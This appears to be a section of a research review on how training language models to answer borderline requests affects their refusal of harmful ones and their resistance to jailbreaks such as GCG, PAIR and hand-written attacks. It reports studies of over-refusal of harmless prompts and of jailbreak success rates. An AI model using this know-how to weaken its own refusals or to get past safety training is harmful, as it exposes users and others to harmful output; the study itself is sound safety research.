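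Two features of the training probably helped. The answers in *FalseReject* separate the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one, help with the first and warn about the second, which may teach a model to recognise harm better. Tulu-3 also contains refusals of harmful requests, including jailbroken ones, so both copies may have learned to resist jailbreaks from the same data. The experiment therefore shows that borderline training can be safe under favourable conditions, but not what happens when a developer tries to reduce refusals in a model that has already learned to refuse too much.

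In the EVOREFUSE experiment by Wu and colleagues, adding borderline examples to the safety data weakened refusal under jailbreaks, although the model refused every plain request in AdvBench. This result differs from the other study's, but the two studies used different answers, safety data and attacks, any of which could explain the disagreement.

Defences outside training can also improve both measures. *TERM* (2026) describes one that adjusts a model's activations while the model writes a reply. On three models, this defence resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than seven others of the same kind. This is further evidence against a strict trade-off, but it doesn't show how training on borderline requests affects the model itself.

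### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only how a frontier model is trained on borderline requests and then measures its resistance to jailbreaks. The steering and training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, except for one that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse more. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index covers jailbreaks and current models, but it compares finished models, which differ in many ways besides their training on borderline requests.

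Comparing finished models can mislead even when their developers used the same data and methods. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to two copies of each of 75 small pretrained models, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They then measured how often each of the 150 models answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Answer rates correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for only 27% of the pairs from separate runs.

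A controlled study should therefore start every version from the same pretrained model and test many kinds of jailbreak. It should also repeat the training, because the order of the examples alone accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded overall.

The study would need the comparison with ordinary training data described earlier, and both versions of the model would also need to be trained on the same refusals of harmful requests. The researchers would then test both versions on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks of increasing strength. If the version trained on borderline prompts refused the plain requests as often as the other version, but weaker jailbreaks worked on it, borderline training would have reduced its margin against jailbreaks.

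## Can a model learn to answer borderline requests and keep refusing harmful ones?

Every example in Wang and colleagues' main dataset rewarded an answer, so a model could fit the data by refusing less often in general. Contrast training removes this option by including both borderline prompts that are answered and harmful prompts that are refused. In most experiments with contrast training, how often models answered harmful requests changed by only a few percentage points, but in one it rose by 17 points.

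### How contrast training works

Suppose a model refuses a borderline prompt 73% of the time and a harmful one 99% of the time, which correspond to log-odds of refusal of 1 and 5. The developer wants it to answer the borderline prompt. Training could lower the log-odds by 4 on both prompts or only on the borderline one. The table gives the training loss for each outcome, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model correctly answers or refuses.

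| Outcome | Borderline refused | Harmful refused | Loss, borderline data only | Loss, half borderline and half harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 99% | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| Model refuses less everywhere | 5% | 73% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Model refuses only borderline prompts less | 5% | 99% | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If the training data contains only borderline prompts, a model that refuses less everywhere has the same loss as one that tells borderline prompts from harmful ones, so the examples don't favour the safer model. When harmful prompts paired with refusals make up half of the data, the model that refuses less everywhere has about six times the loss of the other.

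However, refused examples have little effect until the model starts to refuse less often. Each one pushes up the log-odds of refusal with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusal. When the log-odds are 5, that strength is only 0.007. If training lowered them to 3, the model would still refuse the prompt 95% of the time, and the strength would be 0.05. Contrast training can therefore preserve refusals of plain harmful requests while the margin against jailbreaks shrinks. A jailbreak that works half the time gives a strength of 0.5, so it is worth including jailbreaks among the refused examples.

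### Adding borderline answers to safety training

Lu and colleagues tried contrast training on three pretrained models that had not yet learned to refuse. Standard training used their earlier mixture of 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. A second version added XSTest's pseudo-harmful prompts with answers. A third kept the standard mixture but first trained the model to represent pseudo-harmful and toxic prompts differently, using the contrastive method described earlier.

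The table shows how often each model replied safely to 938 harmful prompts, how often it answered XSTest's pseudo-harmful prompts, and how often, on average, it answered those in four other test sets. The second and third versions were trained on XSTest, so only the last column measures compliance with new borderline prompts.

| Model | Training | Safe replies to harmful prompts | XSTest answered | Other sets answered |
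|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 72% | 73% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | XSTest answers added | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Prompts separated first | 81% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 95% | 66% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest answers added | 95% | 74% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompts separated first | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 93% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama-3-8B | XSTest answers added | 91% | 84% | 82% |
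| Llama-3-8B | Prompts separated first | 91% | 93% | 92% |

Adding the XSTest answers did not clearly make any model less safe. The two-point drop for Llama-3-8B could be chance in a test of this size. But the models also learned very little from the added answers. They still refused between 16% and 26% of the XSTest prompts after training on answers to them, probably because those answers made up only about 1% of the data. On the other test sets, only Qwen2.5-7B improved, mostly on the hard subset of OR-Bench. Because compliance with borderline requests changed so little, there was little effect that could have spread to harmful ones.

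Separating the prompts first gives better evidence. It raised compliance on the other test sets by 10 to 16 points, while safety rose by 9 points in the smallest model and fell by 1 or 2 points in the others. The method also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the harder of two sets of science questions from 56% to 51%, and a judge model preferred the resulting model's replies to the standard version's only 46% of the time.

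Xue and colleagues tested the cleaned-up versions of harmful prompts, described earlier, as harmless training examples. They trained each model on refusals of harmful prompts plus either 248 of these matched prompts or about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Two of the starting models were "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that rarely refused anything. The table lists the Alpaca results first and the matched-prompt results second.

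| Model | Training | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | ASR on SORRY-Bench | ASR on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, uncensored | Supervised | 99.9% to 59.2% | 1.4% to 8.0% | 0% to 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5, uncensored | Supervised | 99.6% to 51.6% | 0.5% to 4.9% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Supervised, refusing after a compliant opening | 99.9% to 55.3% | 18.2% to 25.1% | 3.3% to 5.8% |
| Llama 3, uncensored | Reinforcement learning | 98.5% to 57.1% | 8.2% to 25.3% | 0.3% to 9.7% |

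The matched prompts greatly reduced over-refusal, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose in every row. It also rose on a third set of harmful prompts. The largest rise, 17 points, came with reinforcement learning. The ASR is based on phrase matching, so the rise may overstate the harm.

The models trained with Alpaca were also unusually strict. The supervised Llama 3 model refused 96% of school maths problems and almost every hard OR-Bench prompt. Lu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B, trained on a similar amount of Alpaca data, answered 59% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. A model that refuses nearly everything has a very low ASR, so some increase was unavoidable once it started answering harmless questions. The two sets of harmless examples also differed greatly in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching.

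Another of their experiments varied how closely the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones. When they replaced the matched prompts with looser paraphrases, the supervised Llama 3 model refused 55% to 60% of ordinary user questions instead of 21%. Its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Closer matches made the model more compliant with both harmless and harmful requests. This fits the earlier prediction that compliance spreads more between similar prompts.

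### What the answers and refusals contain

The borderline examples in *FalseReject* may have done so little harm because their answers help with the safe reading of a request and warn about the unsafe one. One model wrote prompts meant to look unsafe, while another judged whether they really were. The researchers then kept only prompts that at least one of four other models refused and that a final check judged harmless.

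Zhang and colleagues trained five pretrained models on Tulu-3 data, with and without 1,300 of these examples, and tested them on four sets of plain harmful requests. In the 20 comparisons, the share of safe replies rose in 13, stayed the same in 5 and fell by a point or less in 2. Llama-3-8B gave useful replies to 99% of FalseReject's own test prompts, up from 57%, and to 65% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, up from 45%. The smaller gain on OR-Bench suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to the style of the training prompts.

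The same team also trained models on OpenThoughts, a collection of general reasoning examples. Without borderline examples, these models were very unsafe. Llama-3-8B replied safely to only 17% of AdvBench's harmful requests. Adding borderline examples raised the share to 100%, and the model still gave useful replies to all of OR-Bench's hard prompts. The borderline answers were written to avoid outright refusals, but they contained warnings. In this case, the model learned caution from those warnings and applied it to harmful requests.

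The scoring may make these results look better than they are. Safe partial compliance counts as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that gave such a reply to every prompt would score 100% on both, even if it couldn't tell them apart. When nine people labelled each of 500 replies, their majority label matched the judge model's 92.5% of the time, so the labels are fairly reliable, but this doesn't fix the scoring problem.

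The wording of the refusals in training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits the refusals in safety data into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of the reason. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock statements make models more likely to rely on superficial cues. This fits Labunets's finding that refusals with the same opening push the model in the same direction whatever the topic.

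### Contrast training on jailbreaks

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested contrast training on finished chat models and included jailbreaks in the training data. They took 5,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak-style requests, and sampled 64 replies to each from the model they planned to train. They kept about 2,400 prompts that had produced both harmful and safe replies. They measured how hard each prompt was for the model by the share of its replies that were harmful.

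The researchers trained each model on half of these prompts, either the hardest half or a random half, paired with the model's own safe replies. In a second version, they alternated the same prompts with an equal number of harmless ones that looked like jailbreaks, such as long role-play scenarios with an innocent request. They paired the harmless prompts with answers the model itself had given.

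| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Random half with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Hardest half with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 20.1% | 14.3% |
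| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Random half | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Random half with look-alikes | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Hardest half with look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% |

Training on the look-alikes cut refusals of harmless prompts by 24 to 49 points and raised jailbreak success by 2 to 6 points. In log-odds, the rise in jailbreak success was about half to nine-tenths as large as the drop in refusals. This comparison is rough because it averages over many prompts, but it suggests that a good deal of the added compliance still spread to harmful prompts. That is plausible, since the harmful and harmless prompts used the same kinds of role-play and hypothetical framing.

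Even so, jailbreaks on WildJailbreak succeeded less often than before any of this training. The one exception was on another test set, WildGuardMix, where the success rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was 4.4% after training on the random half with look-alikes, up from 3.2% originally.

Gupta and colleagues also trained the models on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, a comparison that many other studies lack. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, this raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.1% to 8.1% in the larger model and from 8.0% to 16.6% in the smaller one. The rate was between 0% and 1.7% in the models trained on jailbreaks and look-alikes. The refusals in that mixture therefore more than offset the increase in harmful replies to plain requests that fine-tuning on harmless data alone would have caused.

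### Which harmless prompts to include

In *Safety for Whom?*, researchers at Multiverse Computing studied policy-dependent requests about politics. They wanted Qwen3-8B to explain political facts but refuse to write propaganda or targeted persuasion. Training it on about 40,000 refusals alone raised its refusal rate on the persuasion requests from 9% to 85%. Unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, although all the training prompts were political. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%. The researchers then tried three kinds of harmless data to reduce this over-refusal.

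General compliance data consisted of about 5,000 harmless prompts from the SafeChain dataset, with answers. After 12 passes through the data, 18% to 21% of replies were unsafe in runs that included it, compared with 0.2% in a run with refusals only. Most of the gain in general safety had disappeared. Replacing SafeChain's answers with Qwen's own cut XSTest refusals from 15% to 5% in one pair of runs and from 25% to 4% in another. The paper describes the rise in unsafe replies from this replacement as "modest".

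General compliance data may have weakened safety so much because of the topics in the training data. All the refused prompts were about politics and most of the answered ones probably weren't, so a model could fit both by refusing political requests and answering everything else. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of shortcut, but here it leads the model to comply with harmful requests on other topics. The training method may also have contributed, since it kept the model's replies to harmless prompts close to those of the original model, which was much less safe.

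The researchers also tried training on about 12,000 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, such as "shoot" in a competitive game. This led to fewer unsafe replies than training on SafeChain's data, and less over-refusal on XSTest. The paper contradicts itself on whether it also led to fewer unsafe replies than training on refusals alone. The main text reports a decrease, but a figure caption reports a rise from near zero. The caption is more plausible, because training on refusals alone had left almost no unsafe replies to remove.

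The third kind of data came from the paired prompts described at the start, such as a question about constitutional problems in Pakistan after a coup and a request for an argument that the army should be disbanded. The prompts in a pair share a topic, so the model has to learn to tell them apart by what the user wants it to do. The table shows the effect of adding about 5,000 answered prompts from these pairs to refusals and SafeChain data.

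| Model | Pairs | Harmless side refused | Harmful side refused | Unsafe replies, general tests | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Without | 53.0% | 90.6% | 18.5% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | With | 4.6% | 87.8% | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Without | 82.0% | 85.3% | 45.5% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | With | 28.7% | 81.0% | 44.0% | 19.2% |

Training on the answers made both models much more willing to explain political facts and only slightly more willing to write propaganda. It had almost no effect on the general safety tests or XSTest. In a separate comparison without SafeChain data, refusals of harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, and refusals of harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%. In runs without that data, the rate of unsafe replies on the general tests varied by less than one percentage point on average. The researchers attribute this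 to a floor effect, which suggests that the rate stayed near zero.

Closely paired examples therefore seem to produce the most selective change, but they need to cover every topic where a developer wants that change. Small differences between results are uncertain, because two runs that differed only in random seed could have XSTest refusal rates up to 8 percentage points apart.

### Why the experiments disagree

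The experiments in this section suggest that training a model to answer borderline requests makes it only slightly less safe, but Wang and colleagues found that such training could remove most refusals. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| Study | Starting model | Refusals of harmful prompts in the data | Jailbreaks tested | Change in harmful compliance |
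|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Safety-trained | None | No | Large rise |
| Lu and colleagues, XSTest answers added | Pretrained | 1,000 | No | Between −5 and +2 points |
| Xue and colleagues | Mostly uncensored | Yes | In one of four settings | +1 to +17 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretrained | Some, in Tulu-3 | Yes | Mostly a slight fall |
| Gupta and colleagues | Safety-trained | Half of the data | Yes | +2 to +6 points |
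| *Safety for Whom?*, pairs | Safety-trained | More than 32,000 | In the general tests | +3 to +4 points on political requests |

The lack of refusals in Wang and colleagues' data is probably the most important difference. To help show its effect, the next table gives the signal detection measures introduced at the start for one model from each study, either before and after borderline training or without and with borderline examples. A higher c means the model is less ready to refuse, and a higher d′ means its replies better separate harmful requests from borderline ones.

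| Study and model | Harmful requests refused or answered safely | Borderline refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 99% to 6% | 34% to 2% | 2.7 to 0.5 | −1.0 to 1.8 |
| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 95% to 95% | 66% to 47% | 1.2 to 1.7 | −1.0 to −0.8 |
| Xue and colleagues, Llama 3, supervised | 99% to 92% | 99.9% to 59% | −0.8 to 1.2 | −2.6 to −0.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 92% to 95% | 47% to 23% | 1.5 to 2.4 | −0.7 to −0.4 |
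| Gupta and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, random half | 97% to 92% | 79% to 30% | 1.1 to 1.9 | −1.3 to −0.4 |
| *Safety for Whom?*, Qwen3-8B | 92% to 88% | 33% to 4% | 1.8 to 2.9 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

All six models became less ready to refuse. In the five contrast experiments, the models also got better at telling borderline requests from harmful ones, which limited or prevented the rise in compliance with harmful requests. When trained on data without refusals, Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its ability to tell them apart.

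The studies used different tests and judges, so only the direction of change within each row is meaningful. Wang and colleagues measured borderline refusals on the same prompts they used for training, and they measured harm by counting replies without refusal phrases, which overstates it. Lu and colleagues' other two models changed little on either measure. Gupta and colleagues' model had a d′ of 2.0 before they trained it. Training on refusals alone halved that value, and the look-alikes only restored it.

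Differences between the starting models probably matter less. Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues began with pretrained models, which could learn what to answer and what to refuse at the same time, so their results show that a developer can prevent some over-refusal. That may be easier than removing it from a finished model. But Gupta and colleagues started from safety-trained models and still found only a moderate loss, so starting from one doesn't by itself lead to a large loss.

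The size of the required change is harder to rule out as an explanation. Wang and colleagues searched for wordings that the model was likely to refuse, but in the contrast experiments, the original models would have answered most of the borderline training prompts. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 17.5% of Gupta and colleagues' look-alikes on each attempt, and they dropped any look-alike that it refused four times in a row. Most of the contrast experiments therefore kept new safety training from causing over-refusal, rather than teaching a model to answer prompts it had firmly refused.

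ACTOR and EVOREFUSE come closer to that, because both used safety-trained models and borderline prompts that the models often refused, and both included harmful prompts in the data. Neither reduced refusal of plain harmful requests much, but EVOREFUSE's borderline examples made the model somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks, and ACTOR tested refusal only on plain requests. Including refusals in the training data thus seems to preserve refusal of plain harmful requests even when the model has to change a lot, but there is little evidence on jailbreaks.

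The proportion of borderline prompts in the training data also differs, from about 10% in FalseReject to about 1% in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues found little harmful compliance when at least half of the training data were similar ordinary instructions, even if the data included no refusals. Part of the apparent success of contrast training may therefore come from diluting the borderline prompts with other data.

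### When there is no agreed right answer

Contrast training depends on labels that a model can infer from the text of a request. Pseudo-harmful prompts and the political pairs both have such labels. People may disagree about whether a model should write propaganda, but once a developer has chosen a rule, the wording of each request shows whether the rule allows it.

Dual-use requests often don't meet the condition. Suppose a share q of the people who send a particular question intend harm, and a developer labels each copy of the question by the sender's intention. If the model refuses with probability p, its average loss is

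L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. If 10% of the senders intend harm, the model learns to refuse the question at random 10% of the time. It then refuses 10% of the honest users and answers 90% of the others, and more examples of the same kind don't improve this.

Datasets of borderline prompts include some requests that could come from either well-meaning or malicious users. FalseReject's instructions for generating prompts give a question about the most lethal pressure points on the human body as a good example of a harmless request, but a martial arts teacher and an attacker could both send it. A FalseReject-style answer, which includes a warning, gives both of them the same reply. OpenAI's safe completions, which limit the harmful detail in a reply, also remove the need to guess the user's intention.

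## Does the training method change how far compliance spreads?

The training method could affect whether a model learns to help within limits or simply to stop refusing, because each method reinforces something different, even on the same borderline prompts. Supervised fine-tuning makes one particular answer more likely, while preference training makes an answer more likely relative to a refusal. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards any reply that is both safe and helpful.

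### What each method rewards

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer a borderline prompt x that it now refuses. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes −log π(y⁺ | x), where y⁺ is the desired answer and π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model gives it. Refusals become less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of preference training that needs no separate reward score. It adds a second reply, y⁻, that the developer wants the model to avoid:

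L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here π₀ is the model before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from π₀ before the training signal weakens. If y⁻ is the model's own refusal, DPO directly lowers the probability of that refusal. Refusals of harmful requests use much of the same wording, so they could become less likely too, unless the data also contains harmful prompts for which a refusal is the preferred reply.

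Reinforcement learning instead scores replies that the model writes itself. For safe completions, Yuan and colleagues use the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a reply that follows OpenAI's policy and 0 for a severe violation. Helpfulness is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives.

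The table applies this reward to a dual-use request, with made-up scores. The last column shows a simpler reward that depends only on whether the model answered.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | h × s | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 |

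The simpler reward scores a fully detailed answer and an overview the same. Safe-completion training scores the overview highest, and the fully detailed answer no higher than a bare refusal. If behaviour learned on dual-use requests spreads to harmful ones, learning to give overviews should do less damage than learning to give fully detailed answers.

### How well safe completions work

OpenAI's training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant policy and writes its reasoning and a reply. Another model filters out unsafe replies, and OpenAI fine-tunes on the rest with the policy text removed from the prompts. These examples include direct answers, general answers that leave out restricted detail, and refusals that offer alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward described above.

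For example, GPT-5 answered the opening pyrotechnics question with a checklist of questions for the manufacturer and a circuit template without numbers, but withheld the currents and battery types. Intent still matters only when a user states a wish to do harm, in which case the model should refuse under the policy even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair used a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini. Its two models had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data, and differed only in the safety-training method. The production pair was o3, which OpenAI trained with refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it trained with safe completions. All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a grading model sorted the prompts by apparent intent.

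In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness, measured only on safe replies, rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts it rose by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale, partly because a bare refusal scores 1 while a refusal with safety advice or alternatives can score 2 or 3. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

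One result in the controlled pair looks like a small spread of compliance. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Most of the dual-use prompts also concern illicit behaviour, so learning to give partial answers would be most likely to affect harmful requests in this category. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures are probably less severe.

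The researchers also rated the severity of unsafe replies. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A model could lower this share by giving more mildly harmful replies, without giving fewer severe ones. However, when the researchers counted severe failures as a share of all replies to the main set of prompts, they again found a shift towards milder harm.

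Human reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so they weren't simply rating how well a model followed the rules it was trained on.

| Model | Rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

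The two production models differ in architecture, data and general capability as well as training method, so comparing them can't isolate the method's effect. The controlled pair does isolate it, but the method combines several changes. Safe completions changed both the supervised examples and the reward, and OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, so we can't tell which change helped.

Neither pair compares a model with and without borderline training, so the results don't measure how far compliance spread. The evaluation took its prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use and had no separate jailbreak test, so it could have missed a loss of jailbreak resistance like the one in the steering experiments.

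### Reasons instead of stock apologies

Changing how refusals are written can reduce over-refusal without training the model on borderline requests. Kim and Kim trained four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts with refusals. Each refusal contained a stock apology, a reason or both. The table shows the share of prompts that the models answered after training on refusals with both, and after training on refusals with only a reason. The last column averages the results for four sets of harmful prompts, some of which include jailbreaks.

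| Model | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful | Jailbreak-style sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% to 71% | 41% to 60% | 2% to 2% | 2% to 6% | 21% to 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% to 75% | 55% to 77% | 1% to 4% | 0% to 6% | 16% to 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% to 68% | 51% to 69% | 1% to 0% | 3% to 3% | 14% to 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% to 65% | 55% to 76% | 2% to 3% | 2% to 3% | 16% to 15% |

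Dropping the apology increased the share of harmless prompts that each model answered by 18 to 32 percentage points. Harmful compliance fell in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and jailbreak-style set, stayed the same in 6 and rose in 2. It did not rise for any model on WildJailbreak, which contains many real jailbreak tactics.

The rise on MaliciousInstruct may come from how the replies were judged. When Kim and Kim had GPT-5.1 grade them, harmful compliance differed by at most 3 points between the two kinds of training, in no consistent direction. Phrase matching would be unreliable here because these models can refuse by explaining why a request is dangerous, without apologizing.

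They also varied how specific the reasons were. Compared with generic reasons, reasons that named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, raised compliance with harmless prompts by 6 to 17 points, but they also raised compliance with harmful prompts by 1 to 5 points in all eight comparisons. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, harmful compliance rose in six comparisons and stayed the same in two. Specific reasons therefore seem to bring back a small trade-off.

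Further tests suggest that the fixed opening causes much of the over-refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. With 15 different apologies, compliance was 55%. The effect could also be specific to one word. When only the refusals for prompts containing "shoot" began with an apology, compliance with harmless prompts containing that word fell from 88% to 72%. When the apologies were used for other words instead, compliance with the harmless "shoot" prompts was 88% or higher.

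A single sentence of reasoning worked about as well as the full reason, so length doesn't explain the difference. The same pattern held in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

*POROver* (Karaman, Zabir and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on 2,000 short refusals from GPT-3.5 answered only 11.1% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. When trained on 20,000 longer, more detailed GPT-4o replies to harmful prompts, it answered 57.6% and was about as safe. The second training set was also ten times larger, so this is weaker evidence about wording than Kim and Kim's comparison.

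None of these models trained on borderline prompts, so the experiments can't show how far compliance would spread from such training.

### Preference training on prompts the model refused

Karaman and colleagues then used DPO to reduce the remaining over-refusal. For OR-Bench prompts that the model refused, they used its refusal as the rejected reply and the most helpful of up to eight GPT-4o answers as the preferred one. They mixed these pairs with pairs for harmful prompts, in which GPT-4o's safest reply was preferred and its least safe reply was rejected.

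Llama-3.1-8B then answered 82.1% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 57.6%. Its share of safe replies to OR-Bench's toxic prompts fell from 98.6% to 97.9%, an increase from about 9 unsafe replies to 14. Microsoft's Phi-3-7B changed similarly, rising from 54.8% to 85.0% on the hard prompts and falling from 98.5% to 97.9% on safety. The safety results call for some caution because the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the safe replies for training and graded safety afterwards.

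When the researchers left out the harmful pairs, safety fell significantly and the model answered only slightly more borderline prompts. They suggest that without harmful examples, the model learns to comply with everything. So preference training needs contrast data, as supervised training does.

Karaman and colleagues conclude that the method preserves resistance to jailbreaks, but their figures suggest a small loss. The table gives attack success on 100 harmful requests before and after DPO. PAIR uses another model to rewrite a request repeatedly, and the last column covers jailbreaks that people wrote.

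| Model | GCG | PAIR | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% to 13% | 16% to 22% | 88% to 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with Llama 3 70B replacing GPT-4o | 6% to 8% | 11% to 14% | 57% to 62% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 18% to 18% | 30% to 31% | 4% to 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% to 17% | 15% to 17% | 70% to 70% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 16% to 22% | 26% to 29% | 23% to 23% |

Attack success rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons and never fell. Each rise on its own could be due to chance in a test of this size, and the comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same 100 requests. But if DPO had no effect, some of the rates should have fallen.

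The results for Llama-3.1-8B also fit a shared loss of margin. In log-odds, refusal of the hard OR-Bench prompts fell by 1.2, while safety fell by 0.4 on plain toxic prompts, 0.5 under GCG attacks and 0.4 under PAIR attacks. The change on harmful prompts was about a third as large as the change on borderline ones, even though the training data included harmful prompts.

The experiment doesn't show whether DPO spreads compliance more or less than supervised fine-tuning would, because the researchers didn't train a supervised version on the same prompts and answers.

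### Examples placed in the prompt

The main evidence that preference training limits the spread of compliance comes from Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* They placed examples of compliance in the conversation before a harmful request and did not train any models themselves. Models can pick up a pattern from such examples (in-context learning), but the effect ends with the conversation.

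Each example showed an assistant helping with either a harmless or a harmful request. The conversation then ended with one of 1,404 harmful requests from three test sets. A classifier labelled each reply as refusal or compliance, so the results don't show how much help the models gave.

Dai and Patel tested whether a model learns a general rule to comply, in which case only the total number of demonstrations should matter. They kept the total fixed and varied the share that was harmful. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. It changed little in GPT-OSS-20B, but the share still had a detectable effect with 32 or more demonstrations. Harmless and harmful demonstrations were therefore not interchangeable for any of the models.

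To measure the effect of the harmless demonstrations separately, they kept the number of harmful ones at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

where N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations. A positive β₂ means that harmless demonstrations make the model more likely to comply with the harmful request. The last column shows what the fitted β₂ implies for the odds of compliance when the number of harmless demonstrations rises from 0 to 31.

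| Model | β₂ | Odds of harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Fall by 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Fall by 50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | Fall by 4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Rise by 12% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, 48 harmless demonstrations more than cancelled the effect of 16 harmful ones, and the model complied about 10 points less often than with no demonstrations. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce such models' role as a helpful and harmless assistant. The harmful demonstrations always came right before the request, where they have the most influence, so their distance from the request doesn't explain the effect. The rise in GPT-OSS-20B is weak evidence of a real effect, since it is small and the statistical test treats repeated uses of the same request as independent.

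Dai and Patel also used borderline prompts from OR-Bench as the harmless demonstrations and found the same overall trends. But they kept the total number of demonstrations fixed in that test, so each borderline demonstration replaced a harmful one. Compliance could have fallen only because there were fewer harmful demonstrations. They didn't estimate a separate β₂ for borderline prompts, so we don't know whether adding them would raise or lower harmful compliance.

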